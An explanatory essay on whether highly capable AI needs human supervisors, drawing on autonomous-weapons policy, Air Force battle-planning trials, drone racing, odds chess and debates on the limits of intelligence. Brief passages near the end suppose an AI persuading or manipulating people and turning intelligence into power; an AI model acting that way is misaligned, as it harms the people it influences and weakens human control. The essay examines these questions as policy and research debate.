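# Does a Highly Intelligent AI Need Humans at the Controls to Be Effective?

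## What does it mean for an AI to need humans at the controls?

A person supervises an AI system when they watch it work and can approve, correct or stop what it does. Radiologists check the findings of software that reads scans, safety drivers ride in some self-driving cars, and soldiers confirm the targets that a drone's software proposes. As these systems have become more capable, the people who build, use and study them have begun to disagree about what the supervisor contributes. Military writers have developed the argument in the most detail, so many of the definitions come from weapons policy, but the argument applies to any machine that can act by itself.

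One side sees the human supervisor as the weakest part of the system. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make this case in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Today's drones, they write, depend on an unbroken link to an operator, and most drift off course or crash when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. It can take three to six people to hit one target with one small drone. People also can't read all the data a large force of drones would produce, or make decisions fast enough to keep up with it. The same reasoning extends to any AI that decides better and faster than the person checking it. That person mostly delays good decisions and sometimes reverses them, and has fewer bad decisions to catch as the AI improves. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent AI has almost no need for a supervisor.

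The other side holds that effectiveness depends on judgement, and that machines lack it. Ramos (2026) argues this in *We Shot the Wrong People*, drawing on a mistake he made while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio traffic, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same place, and he gave permission to fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped him, but he still wants a person to make the decision. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers tell these apart by reading intent and context, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes, and he does not expect more data or computing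 power to change that.

The story is awkward evidence for human judgement, because human judgement failed in it. Ramos's case rests instead on his claim about what machines cannot do, which he limits to close combat on the ground. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them, so the two sides agree about more than their tone suggests. They disagree about whether more intelligent machines will be able to handle the remaining hard cases, or whether those cases require something that intelligence does not provide. This is difficult to settle partly because the concept of judgement is itself disputed, and is harder to define than "effective", "at the controls" or "intelligent".

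### What counts as effective

Operational effectiveness is how reliably an operation achieves its stated aim, how much it costs, how long it takes and how much unwanted harm it does. One way of running an operation can do better on some of these measures and worse on others. For example, a company that delivers parcels by drone could have a remote supervisor approve every landing, or let the drone land by itself. The figures below are invented.

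| Per 1,000 deliveries | Supervisor approves each landing | Drone lands by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels that arrive | 980 | 970 |
| Average time | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Operating cost | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Accidents | 1 | 4 |

The supervisor reduces accidents and lost parcels but adds time and expense, so whether a manager keeps the supervisor depends on which of these the manager counts. Converting everything into money does not settle the matter. Without the supervisor, the service saves $3,000 but loses ten more parcels and has three more accidents. At $40 a parcel, the saving falls to $2,600, so the drone does better alone if the average accident costs less than about $870. That is plausible if the accidents are cracked greenhouse panes, but absurd if a child loses an eye in one of them. And if the parcels hold blood for an operating theatre, the ten minutes may matter more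 than anything else in the table.

The drone and the supervisor are the same in all these cases, and only the criteria for effectiveness change. Anyone who claims that a machine is more effective without people therefore needs to state the criteria they are using.

### The jobs people do

"Needing humans" is just as loose, because people do at least five different jobs around an autonomous system:

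- setting its goal, and the limits within which it may pursue that goal
- supplying information that it cannot get for itself
- approving or stopping its actions while it works
- doing physical work, such as loading, repairing and carrying
- answering for the result

A human at the controls approves or stops an AI's actions. An AI may do well without anyone in that role and still be unable to do its job without people in other roles. For example, an AI that plans a hospital's deliveries unsupervised still needs someone to decide which wards come first and someone to unload the van.

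In the drone crews that Bondar and Mande describe, an engineer does the physical work of preparing the explosive payload, an operator supplies information by watching the feeds from sensors and electronic-warfare equipment, and the commander decides whether to strike. The pilot's role is less obvious. Someone who steers a drone by hand is doing work that better software could take over, not supervising the machine's decisions, because the machine makes hardly any.

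People can be at the controls of a machine without being near it. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, people steered those machines by remote control. The machines did the physical work in place of soldiers, but people still made all the decisions.

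### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers use three phrases to describe the supervisor's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in time. The human's role can differ between actions of the same system, so a drone may steer itself with nobody watching but still need a person's approval to fire.

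American weapons policy makes similar distinctions in different terms. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. If operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, the system is "operator-supervised", which corresponds to a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This is close to a human in the loop, at least for the choice of target.

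The Department defines a specific group narrowly. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not, so a missile that searches for any tank of a certain model is selecting its own target. A homing missile that an operator fires at a chosen target can count as semi-autonomous, even if the operator is in the loop only at launch and nobody can call the missile back.

The Department allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles do not need this approval.

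These definitions may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year afterwards. In July Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, described the update as pending and complained that people routinely conflate the terms. Bondar and Mande want the new definition to cover the software that assigns targets to a whole force of drones, as well as the drones themselves. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reports that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

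A weapon can also move from one position to another without any change in its design. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, uses the example of the Phalanx, a gun that has defended American warships since 1980. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without anyone approving the shots. The sailor who switches it on can also switch it off, and so is on the loop when they have the time and knowledge to intervene. A missile skimming the waves leaves only two or three seconds to react, so for that missile the sailor is effectively out of the loop.

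Saxton also describes drones made by a company called Occam that wait in cover inside a marked area and attack whatever advances into it. Their developer calls the human "front-loaded", meaning that a person decides in advance how the drones should behave and then lets them run. In terms of the five jobs, someone sets the goal and the limits, but nobody approves the strikes. Whether that counts as human control depends on which job one means by "control", so it helps to name the job.

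### What intelligence is, and what it is not

The Phalanx fires without approval for each shot, though it is not intelligent in any interesting sense. A landmine is even less intelligent, and it also works without a supervisor. For AI systems, intelligence means skill at predicting and at choosing actions across many tasks. Predicting means using available information to fill in what is missing, about the present as well as the future, so a diagnosis counts as a prediction. A chess program that beats every human player but cannot book a train ticket lacks the breadth this definition requires. The question of supervision is most pressing for agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, because one early error can affect everything that follows.

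Intelligence is easy to confuse with power, which is what a system can achieve with the money, machines, access and permissions it has. A brilliant planner with no budget has little power. If an AI achieves more after its owners give it a bank account and a fleet of vans, that is little evidence that it has become more intelligent.

Speed is also separate from intelligence. The Phalanx reacts faster than any gunner because it does a simple computation quickly. If a machine does better unsupervised only because its supervisor is slow, its advantage is reaction time, and a fast but unintelligent machine would have the same advantage.

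Intelligence does not guarantee good aims either. A skilled fraudster, for example, predicts other people very well but uses that skill to cheat them. An AI may therefore be intelligent enough to do its task without help and still pursue a task that nobody wanted. The White House appears to treat aims as something engineers must secure separately, since its memorandum lists "steerability", the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, among the properties that military AI must have.

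### Comparing with and without

The direct way to find out whether a supervisor makes a system more effective is to run the system on the same task with and without the supervisor and compare the results. The comparison has to include the errors the supervisor catches, the good decisions the supervisor spoils, and the time and money supervision takes.

Plenty of impressive evidence fails this test. The Ukrainian study reports that drones which navigate by themselves hit their targets in around 70 to 80 percent of attempts, against 10 to 20 percent without that ability, and that one or two drones now often do a job that used to take eight or nine. These large gains came from replacing human piloting with software, while people still decided whether to strike. The figures show that better software makes a drone more effective, but they don't show how effective the same drone, with the same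 software, would be if it no longer had to wait for a person's permission.

Similarly, a contest between a machine and a human expert doesn't show whether the machine needs supervision. The expert might lose and still improve the machine's work by catching a kind of error it tends to make. Even an expert who wins might be a poor supervisor, because checking someone else's work takes different skills from doing it. A good record under supervision is little evidence by itself that the supervision helped, since the supervisor may have done nothing.

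The test also has to measure the five jobs separately. Suppose the delivery company's supervisor prevents accidents because she knows which customers keep dogs. Her knowledge helps, but the company could give the drone a list of those customers. A test of what her approval adds should give the drone that list in both runs.

Controlled comparisons of this kind are easier to run in a clinic or a forecasting tournament than on a battlefield, where nobody can fight the same engagement twice. The result also applies only to the system and supervisor tested. If the model becomes more capable, or the supervisor has to watch fifty drones instead of one, researchers need to run another trial.

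### Safety and legitimacy

Supervision can fail this test and still be worth having. Unwanted harm reduces effectiveness, but it is only one of several drawbacks to weigh, and an average over ordinary runs can hide a rare disaster. Safety concerns the chance and size of serious harm, including harm to people whom the operation's owners do not count. A stop button that nobody presses in ten thousand flights has added nothing to deliveries, but it may save a life on the next flight. The White House memorandum makes this distinction by defining reliability as performing as required without failure and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and a system can have either without the other.

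Effectiveness and safety can also conflict. A weapon that never fires is safe but useless. The Department of Defense rules out this approach in the directive's glossary, which defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. If the objective is itself harmful, the two goals conflict completely, because a supervisor who halts an AI that is acting against people makes the AI less effective and the people safer.

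Legitimacy concerns what people are owed. Suppose a trial showed that software sentences criminals more consistently than judges do. Many people would still say that a defendant is entitled to a human being who listens and who answers for the sentence. The trial would not refute them, because their claim isn't about consistency. Military policy contains similar commitments. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" of military AI, and NATO's principles require clear human responsibility. As worded, neither requirement depends on whether the human improves the result. Some people also say that accountability makes operations more effective, but that claim needs its own evidence.

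## What does intelligence add to an operation?

People who want to remove the supervisor usually start from the claim that a more intelligent machine runs an operation better. "Better" can mean at least six things here:

- faster decisions, so that the operation acts before the situation changes
- better decisions, meaning choices that are more likely to work
- more options considered before choosing
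- finer physical control of a vehicle, tool or weapon
- many tasks handled at once
- adaptation to an opponent who is trying to make the plan fail

A machine can have one of these advantages without the others. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any accountant but can't suggest ways to save tax. Simple software can provide speed, control and the capacity for many tasks, but better decisions and adaptation depend much more on intelligence.

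### Planning air battles

Some of the most striking figures come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of US Air Force experiments. In a typical round, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers build AI tools for battle managers, who follow an air battle on their screens and match aircraft and weapons to targets. The battle managers then test the tools in a simulated war.

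In the second round, DASH-2, held in July 2025, human staff produced three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about 8 seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The AI tools' rate was 400 times higher, at one plan every 0.8 seconds against one every 320 seconds. A commander who only wants a set of plans to choose from gets it 120 times faster, in 8 seconds instead of 16 minutes. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a lower speed figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, saying that the recommendations came 16 times faster and that there were 30 times as many of them.

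Some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who gave reporters the 8-second figure, said the errors were subtle, such as failing to pick the right sensor for the weather. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the tools were about as accurate as people. But at the same error rate, a tool that makes plans 400 times faster also makes bad plans 400 times faster, and spotting a subtle mistake takes an expert. Claude concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check the plans and make the decision. The need for checking could shrink quickly, though. The companies had only two weeks to write their software, and Henley reports that one change to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than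 90.

Henley also describes a narrower task than "battle plans" suggests. The tools had to find the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 such problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions every three minutes, so a battle manager would have had 0.6 seconds to read each one. That many options are of little use without a good ranking, which the tools also supplied, based on the commander's intent. A longer list helps mainly when it includes an option the battle manager would have missed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something he thinks first of a reconnaissance plane, but a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger.

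In DASH-3, that September, the tools had to produce fuller plans, such as how to protect a disabled Navy ship or where to send aircraft whose base had been damaged. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Only 48 percent of the plans made by people from the American, Canadian and British forces met that standard. The people typically took about 19 minutes, while the tools took less than a minute. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce.

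The staff's 48 percent needs explaining as much as the machines' 97 percent. In *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund told Breaking Defense that he had deliberately taken the staff outside their normal training. They had an hour to solve problems that mixed air, sea, space and cyber operations, and most knew only air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also put them under pressure on purpose. Both the staff and the machines received about 20 pages of briefing documents and spreadsheets. Under stress, the staff forgot or misremembered what they had read, whereas Ohlund said the computer does not forget.

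The winning tool also had a lot of human help. Its developers had cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. Supplying information is one of the five jobs that people do around an autonomous system, and these developers did it unusually well.

The comparison is also lopsided, because it sets the best tool, picked after the event, against typical people. The test was a simulation, and parts of it were simple. It could not model weather properly, so people announced airfield closures and delays manually. The Air Force designed the scenario, judged the plans and reported the results itself. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

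These rounds also don't show what a supervisor contributes. DASH-2 compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, and the DASH-3 figures compare the tools' plans with people's. Neither includes scores for the same tool's plans before and after a battle manager corrected them. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good start. That suggests a person could still improve them, but it is one person's impression, and she may not have been using the best tool.

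The 2026 rounds have added only limited evidence. In May the Air Force ran a larger version called MASH, which chained three tools. Henley explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that one tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons that could do it, and the third added the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could now do five or six. This is the clearest case of a machine helping people to handle many tasks. But the team had also had a week's practice, and developers sitting behind them had changed the software in response to their complaints. Ohlund's team was still analysing the data.

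The Air Force held another round in July, as shown by a photograph in Henley's official account, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The account gives no figures for speed or viability. In it, Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to what sceptics mean by judgement, but they are harder to score because experts may disagree about which plans are good.

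### Flying

Machine piloting should be easier to assess because a dogfight or a race has a winner. In August 2020, in a contest called AlphaDogfight held by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a program by Heron Systems, a small company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. The simulator gave the program the other aircraft's exact position, which real sensors cannot provide. The program also used head-on gun attacks, which pilots avoid in training because they risk a collision.

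AI agents then flew a real jet, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, starting in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over. The flights showed that software could fly a close dogfight without crashing, but the organisers did not publish who won, so it is unclear whether the software flew better than a person.

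The latest military tests are engineering milestones, but they also do not compare the machine with a human pilot. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, describes a programme in Florida in which an AI agent began controlling F-16s in July while pilots in the cockpit monitored it. Two robotic jets, built by Anduril and General Atomics to fly alongside crewed fighters, have each fired a missile over the Mojave Desert. Both shots were at digital targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

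In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* that their drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift responded to what it sensed in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 milliseconds for an expert pilot. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers about one metre in 40 milliseconds and six metres in 220, so Swift could correct its course much sooner. But it was less robust than the champions. Eight of its ten defeats followed a collision with a gate or the other drone, and only two came from flying more slowly.

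Swift raced in a controlled laboratory setting (DeGeurin, 2026, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*). Later systems have needed less outside help. *On Your Own* (2025) reports flying at the level of professional pilots in arenas without the tracking equipment that engineers had used to tune such drones. Earlier that year, a drone from Delft University of Technology won an international race in Abu Dhabi. It beat three human champions in a knockout, and ESA (2025) calls its victory over them the first of its kind. The drone had one camera and a motion sensor, with no GPS and no map of the course, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*.

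*MonoRace* (2026), the Delft team's paper, shows that a small neural network can produce finer control. The network that steers the drone has three layers of 64 artificial neurons and runs 500 times a second. At full speed the drone moves less than six centimetres between commands. A separate network recognises the gates. The steering network's skill is extremely narrow, but it helped to beat the world's best human drone racers.

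A human won the rematch between humans and machines in January 2026. A drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute flew the fastest lap of the whole championship, 12.032 seconds, according to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* (2026). The same team's drone then lost a best-of-nine final 5–4 to the human champion, Minchan Kim. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* describes how Kim often let the drone lead in the early heats, flew cleanly behind it and benefited when it crashed. In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Such a close score is almost no evidence of which of them is better, and Kim was not racing the Delft drone that had won the year before. His tactics are more informative, because they show that he had worked out what kind of opponent he was facing and changed his racing to suit it.

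The machine's side adapted too, but more slowly and with people doing much of the work. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that unfamiliar lighting or disturbed air from another drone could make theirs lose control. She said the team sometimes discovered such problems only after a flight. The Delft software automates part of this work by retuning some of its own settings from flight data, but it also does so after the drone has landed. Other drones are harder to predict than gates. When four autonomous drones raced each other at the same event, two hit gates almost at once, a third spiralled off the course and the fourth finished.

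### Chess with a piece missing

In these races and dogfights the two sides had roughly comparable aircraft, so the results don't show how far skill can make up for a material disadvantage. Chess is a better test of that, because a player can start the game without one of their pieces. A pawn is usually counted as one point, a knight as three and a queen as nine, and each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. A player who starts without a knight loses about 8 percent of their points, and one who starts without the queen loses 23 percent.

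Chess programs, called engines, have been stronger than any human for about two decades, so they can start a game with a piece missing and still sometimes win. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 in a match where Komodo started each game without a knight. Newer programs do better. Developers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, for games that it starts a piece down. Without a knight, it regularly beats grandmasters at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Without a queen, it can still beat many good club players at that speed, though a strong master with time to think should usually win.

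Some of this improvement comes from a better model of the opponent. An ordinary engine chooses its moves on the assumption that the other player will reply well. Against good replies, a player missing a knight will almost certainly lose, so the engine barely distinguishes between a move that sets a difficult problem and one that loses quietly. The adapted versions assume an opponent who makes mistakes. They avoid exchanging pieces, since an extra knight matters more on an emptier board, and they aim for crowded positions where a person is likely to go wrong. They are adapted more to human weakness in general than to the particular opponent.

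Greater skill can therefore offset a material handicap, but how large a handicap depends on the opponent's skill and how much time they have. Being a knight ahead may help a beginner very little but be enough for a grandmaster to win a slow game. No amount of intelligence would make up for the missing knight against perfect play.

Chess is also close to an ideal setting for intelligence. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and pieces always go where they are sent, so an engine can work out the exact position any sequence of moves would produce. The opponent has to wait their turn and cannot call for help. A commander or a company director has none of these advantages. They cannot see everything the opponent has, some of their own people do not follow orders, and missing information and chaos limit how far ahead anyone can calculate. Chess therefore probably overstates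 how much skill can help the weaker side elsewhere.

Outside chess, an intelligent agent might make up for a shortage of resources in ways a chess player can't, such as borrowing money, recruiting an ally or persuading an enemy to defect. But each of these depends on facts the agent has to discover and on people who may refuse. The results from odds chess show that skill can substitute for resources, but not how much skill would make up for a given shortage in a war or a market.

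### Taking the speed away

The DASH-3 figures allow a rough separation of intelligence from speed, by showing how much of the machine's advantage would remain if people were equally fast. If the 19 minutes and the "under a minute" each refer to a single plan, people took about 40 minutes per workable plan and the best tool took about one. Speed accounts for a factor of 19 in this nearly 40-fold gain, and better plans account for a factor of two.

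Even the factor of two may come more from memory than from insight, since Ohlund says people forgot the briefing, while the software retained it. A searchable database might have given the staff much of the same benefit. The Air Force could test this by giving them the database and a whole day. If 97 percent of their plans then passed, the tool's advantage would be speed and recall, which are valuable in a war but do not require a very intelligent machine. For a planner with a week to spare, however, the factor of 19 would be irrelevant and only the factor of two would matter.

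Much of the gain in MASH seems to come from automation, as with the Ukrainian drones that steer themselves to their targets. The tools gathered incoming data and did time-consuming routine work that people had been doing by hand, which freed the battle managers for other tasks.

Games offer better evidence that intelligence adds something of its own, because researchers have slowed the machine down. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy video game StarCraft II, ranked above 99.8 percent of human players on the official ladder while limited to 22 actions in any five seconds, a pace that professionals can match. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a chess network that chooses its move without searching through the moves that might follow, and it reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating against people online. A fast but unintelligent machine such as the Phalanx gun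 could do neither. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on the racing drones, by adding 180 milliseconds to their reaction time and repeating the race, so it is hard to say how much of their success comes from skill and how much from reflexes.

Waiting for a supervisor's approval reduces an advantage in speed but not an advantage in quality. An 8-second plan that waits five minutes for a signature takes a little over five minutes. If a battle manager spent five minutes reading each plan from the best DASH-3 tool, the plan would still be ready in six minutes instead of 19, and it would still be twice as likely to work.

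## Where does more intelligence stop helping?

Returns to intelligence, meaning how much better an outcome gets as the intelligence applied to it increases, vary a lot between tasks, so a more intelligent model doesn't always strengthen the case for removing the human supervisor. A genius plays noughts and crosses no better than a careful ten-year-old, because perfect play is easy. A genius is also no better than anyone else at picking lottery numbers. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argues that even an AI with unlimited thinking power might barely outperform people at some tasks, either because people already do them almost perfectly or because nobody can do them well. Sceptics of powerful AI think many valuable tasks are closer to the second kind than they look.

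### Chaos

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's first measurement is wrong by a small amount δ. After a time t the error is about δe^(λt), where λ is the rate at which errors grow in that system. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives T, how far ahead the forecast is any good:

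T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows very slowly. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely allows about ten more doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), which extends the forecast by about twenty days. Extending it by another twenty days would require measurements a million times more precise than the original ones. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow fastest, so the gain would be even smaller. Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations currently do worse than historical averages after about ten days.

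Intelligence can reduce δ, by designing better instruments and better models. It can't change λ, which is a property of the weather.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) applies the same reasoning to a simplified pinball table, where a ball bounces without friction between three disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are 5 centimetres. A ball slightly off its expected line hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle. The rebound doubles that difference, and the ball drifts further off course as it crosses to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least twice the gap divided by the radius, which is 5 for this table. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, enough to turn a direct hit on the next disk into a miss. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from starting with a much smaller error,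 because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

By the same arithmetic, a player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. A player a million times more precise could predict only eight or nine more.

Yet some people are very good at pinball because, as Heninger explains, they keep the ball away from the disks. They catch it on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. Readers who replied to Heninger and Johnson on the forum LessWrong thought this undermined the whole argument, because an intelligent agent would look for plans that don't require impossible predictions. A farmer who can't know whether it will rain in three weeks can dig a reservoir. The Delft racing drone can fly without predicting its position a minute ahead, because it corrects its course 500 times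 a second.

One reader argued that an agent could steer a chaotic system with very little force if it kept measuring and pushing, because tiny pushes have large effects. Others answered that this control lasts only while the agent stays in contact with the system, and that it becomes much harder when someone else is working against it. Chaos therefore limits how far ahead anyone can plan without corrections. That limit matters most for actions nobody can correct, such as releasing a new species or starting a war.

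Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain may make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate, because their reactions would be partly unpredictable. A reader objected that many ordinary people are already good at manipulating others. A fraudster, for example, can succeed without predicting each victim's reaction, as long as enough victims pay.

### Missing data and slow experiments

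A second limit, the time it takes to gather new data, applies even where nothing is chaotic. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, described it in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He was answering a scenario in which a new AI works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives the ingredients for advanced nanotechnology. Kelly thought this scenario rested on "thinkism", the mistaken belief that thinking alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything ever published, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Collecting it takes experiments on living things, and being smarter doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Similarly, he argued, physicists a thousand times smarter would still have to build a collider to learn anything new about particles.

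Part of the scenario that Kelly mocked has since come true. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of natural proteins so well that its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It got far more out of the existing data than people had, but to learn at all it needed the protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, tries to say when each side is right. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, so he has a commercial interest in high returns to intelligence, but he gives a careful list of things that hold them down. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a project that is waiting for something else gains little from more intelligence. He lists five factors that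 a project may be waiting for, or may be unable to get past:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells, hardware and people respond at their own pace
- data, which may not exist
- intrinsic complexity, including chaos
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and rules on clinical trials
- physical laws, such as the speed of light

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and six of waiting for experiments. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut the total to six years, making development about 1.7 times faster. Faster thinking couldn't reduce it further, because the remaining time is all spent waiting for experiments. The Air Force's planning tools have a similar limit, since writing a plan in 8 seconds doesn't make the aircraft fly faster.

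A more intelligent researcher also chooses better experiments, which answers Kelly's objection. If the AI in this example needed half as many experiments, the wait would fall from six years to three. Amodei expects AI to learn more from a first round of experiments, so that the second can focus on the important questions. Given more time, it might avoid the bottleneck altogether, for instance by finding a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals. He predicts that other factors will severely limit what intelligence can do at first and limit it less over time, although the limits set by physical laws will remain.

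His best example is CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could be used for editing. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate or more. This is a guess, and hindsight makes it look more plausible, because a missed connection is easy to see once someone has made it and nobody counts the equally promising ideas that led nowhere. Biologists also spent part of those 25 years finding out what the bacterial system did, so some of the delay was the slow laboratory work that Kelly had in mind.

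### Surroundings, tools and power

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain develops with a particular body, upbringing and culture, and he doubted that it would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had few chances to use their abilities. In his view, most human problem-solving ability lies in books, tools and institutions rather than in individual brains. He also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over their circumstances, and inferred that a machine with a superhuman brain wouldn't either.

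Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that all human brains are nearly the same, so differences between people reveal little about what a very different mind could do. For example, even the smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but humans have reached the Moon. He accepted that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings but denied that it must need a lot. AlphaGo Zero, another DeepMind program, studied no human games and taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any person.

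Yudkowsky's point about human brains seems right, and it answers the argument from IQ. Go is a very favourable example, though. A program can play millions of games against itself inside a computer, each with an exact result, so it doesn't need the slow experiments that worried Kelly. An AI learning to run a hospital can't practise on a million hospitals. Yudkowsky also concedes more than his tone suggests about the limits of faster thinking. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with computers to use but no new laboratory experiments, and guesses that progress might be fifty times faster. By his own estimate, limits other than thinking speed would cancel 95 percent of the extra speed. A fiftyfold gain would still be enormous, which is the point he cares about.

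In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to get things done. People today have much the same brains as their ancient ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. If so, people could keep even a very capable AI in check by limiting its tools and access. Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, but they see it as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of".

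In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding similarly distinguishes cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals. He writes elsewhere that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would not be faster and we would not have more energy to run them. Many engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 percent of the efficiency that physics allows, so engineers could double their efficiency only once or twice more. If there were a million times as many programmers, hardware and energy would be scarce instead.

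The obvious reply is that intelligence helps an agent acquire power. A capable AI can earn money and win arguments, and it is the kind of AI a company will most want to give a bank account. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that evidence has refuted or will soon refute some of their predictions. They expected AI not to do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion prediction matters more here, because an agent that can persuade people has a direct way to turn intelligence into power.

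The blogger Scott Alexander describes a more sweeping reply in an essay featured on the SSC Podcast (2025). A chimpanzee might feel safe from humans at the top of a tree, because it could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. People who list things a superintelligence can't do may be in the same position. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it can't show that any particular limit is false, because the same argument could be used equally well to defend perpetual motion.

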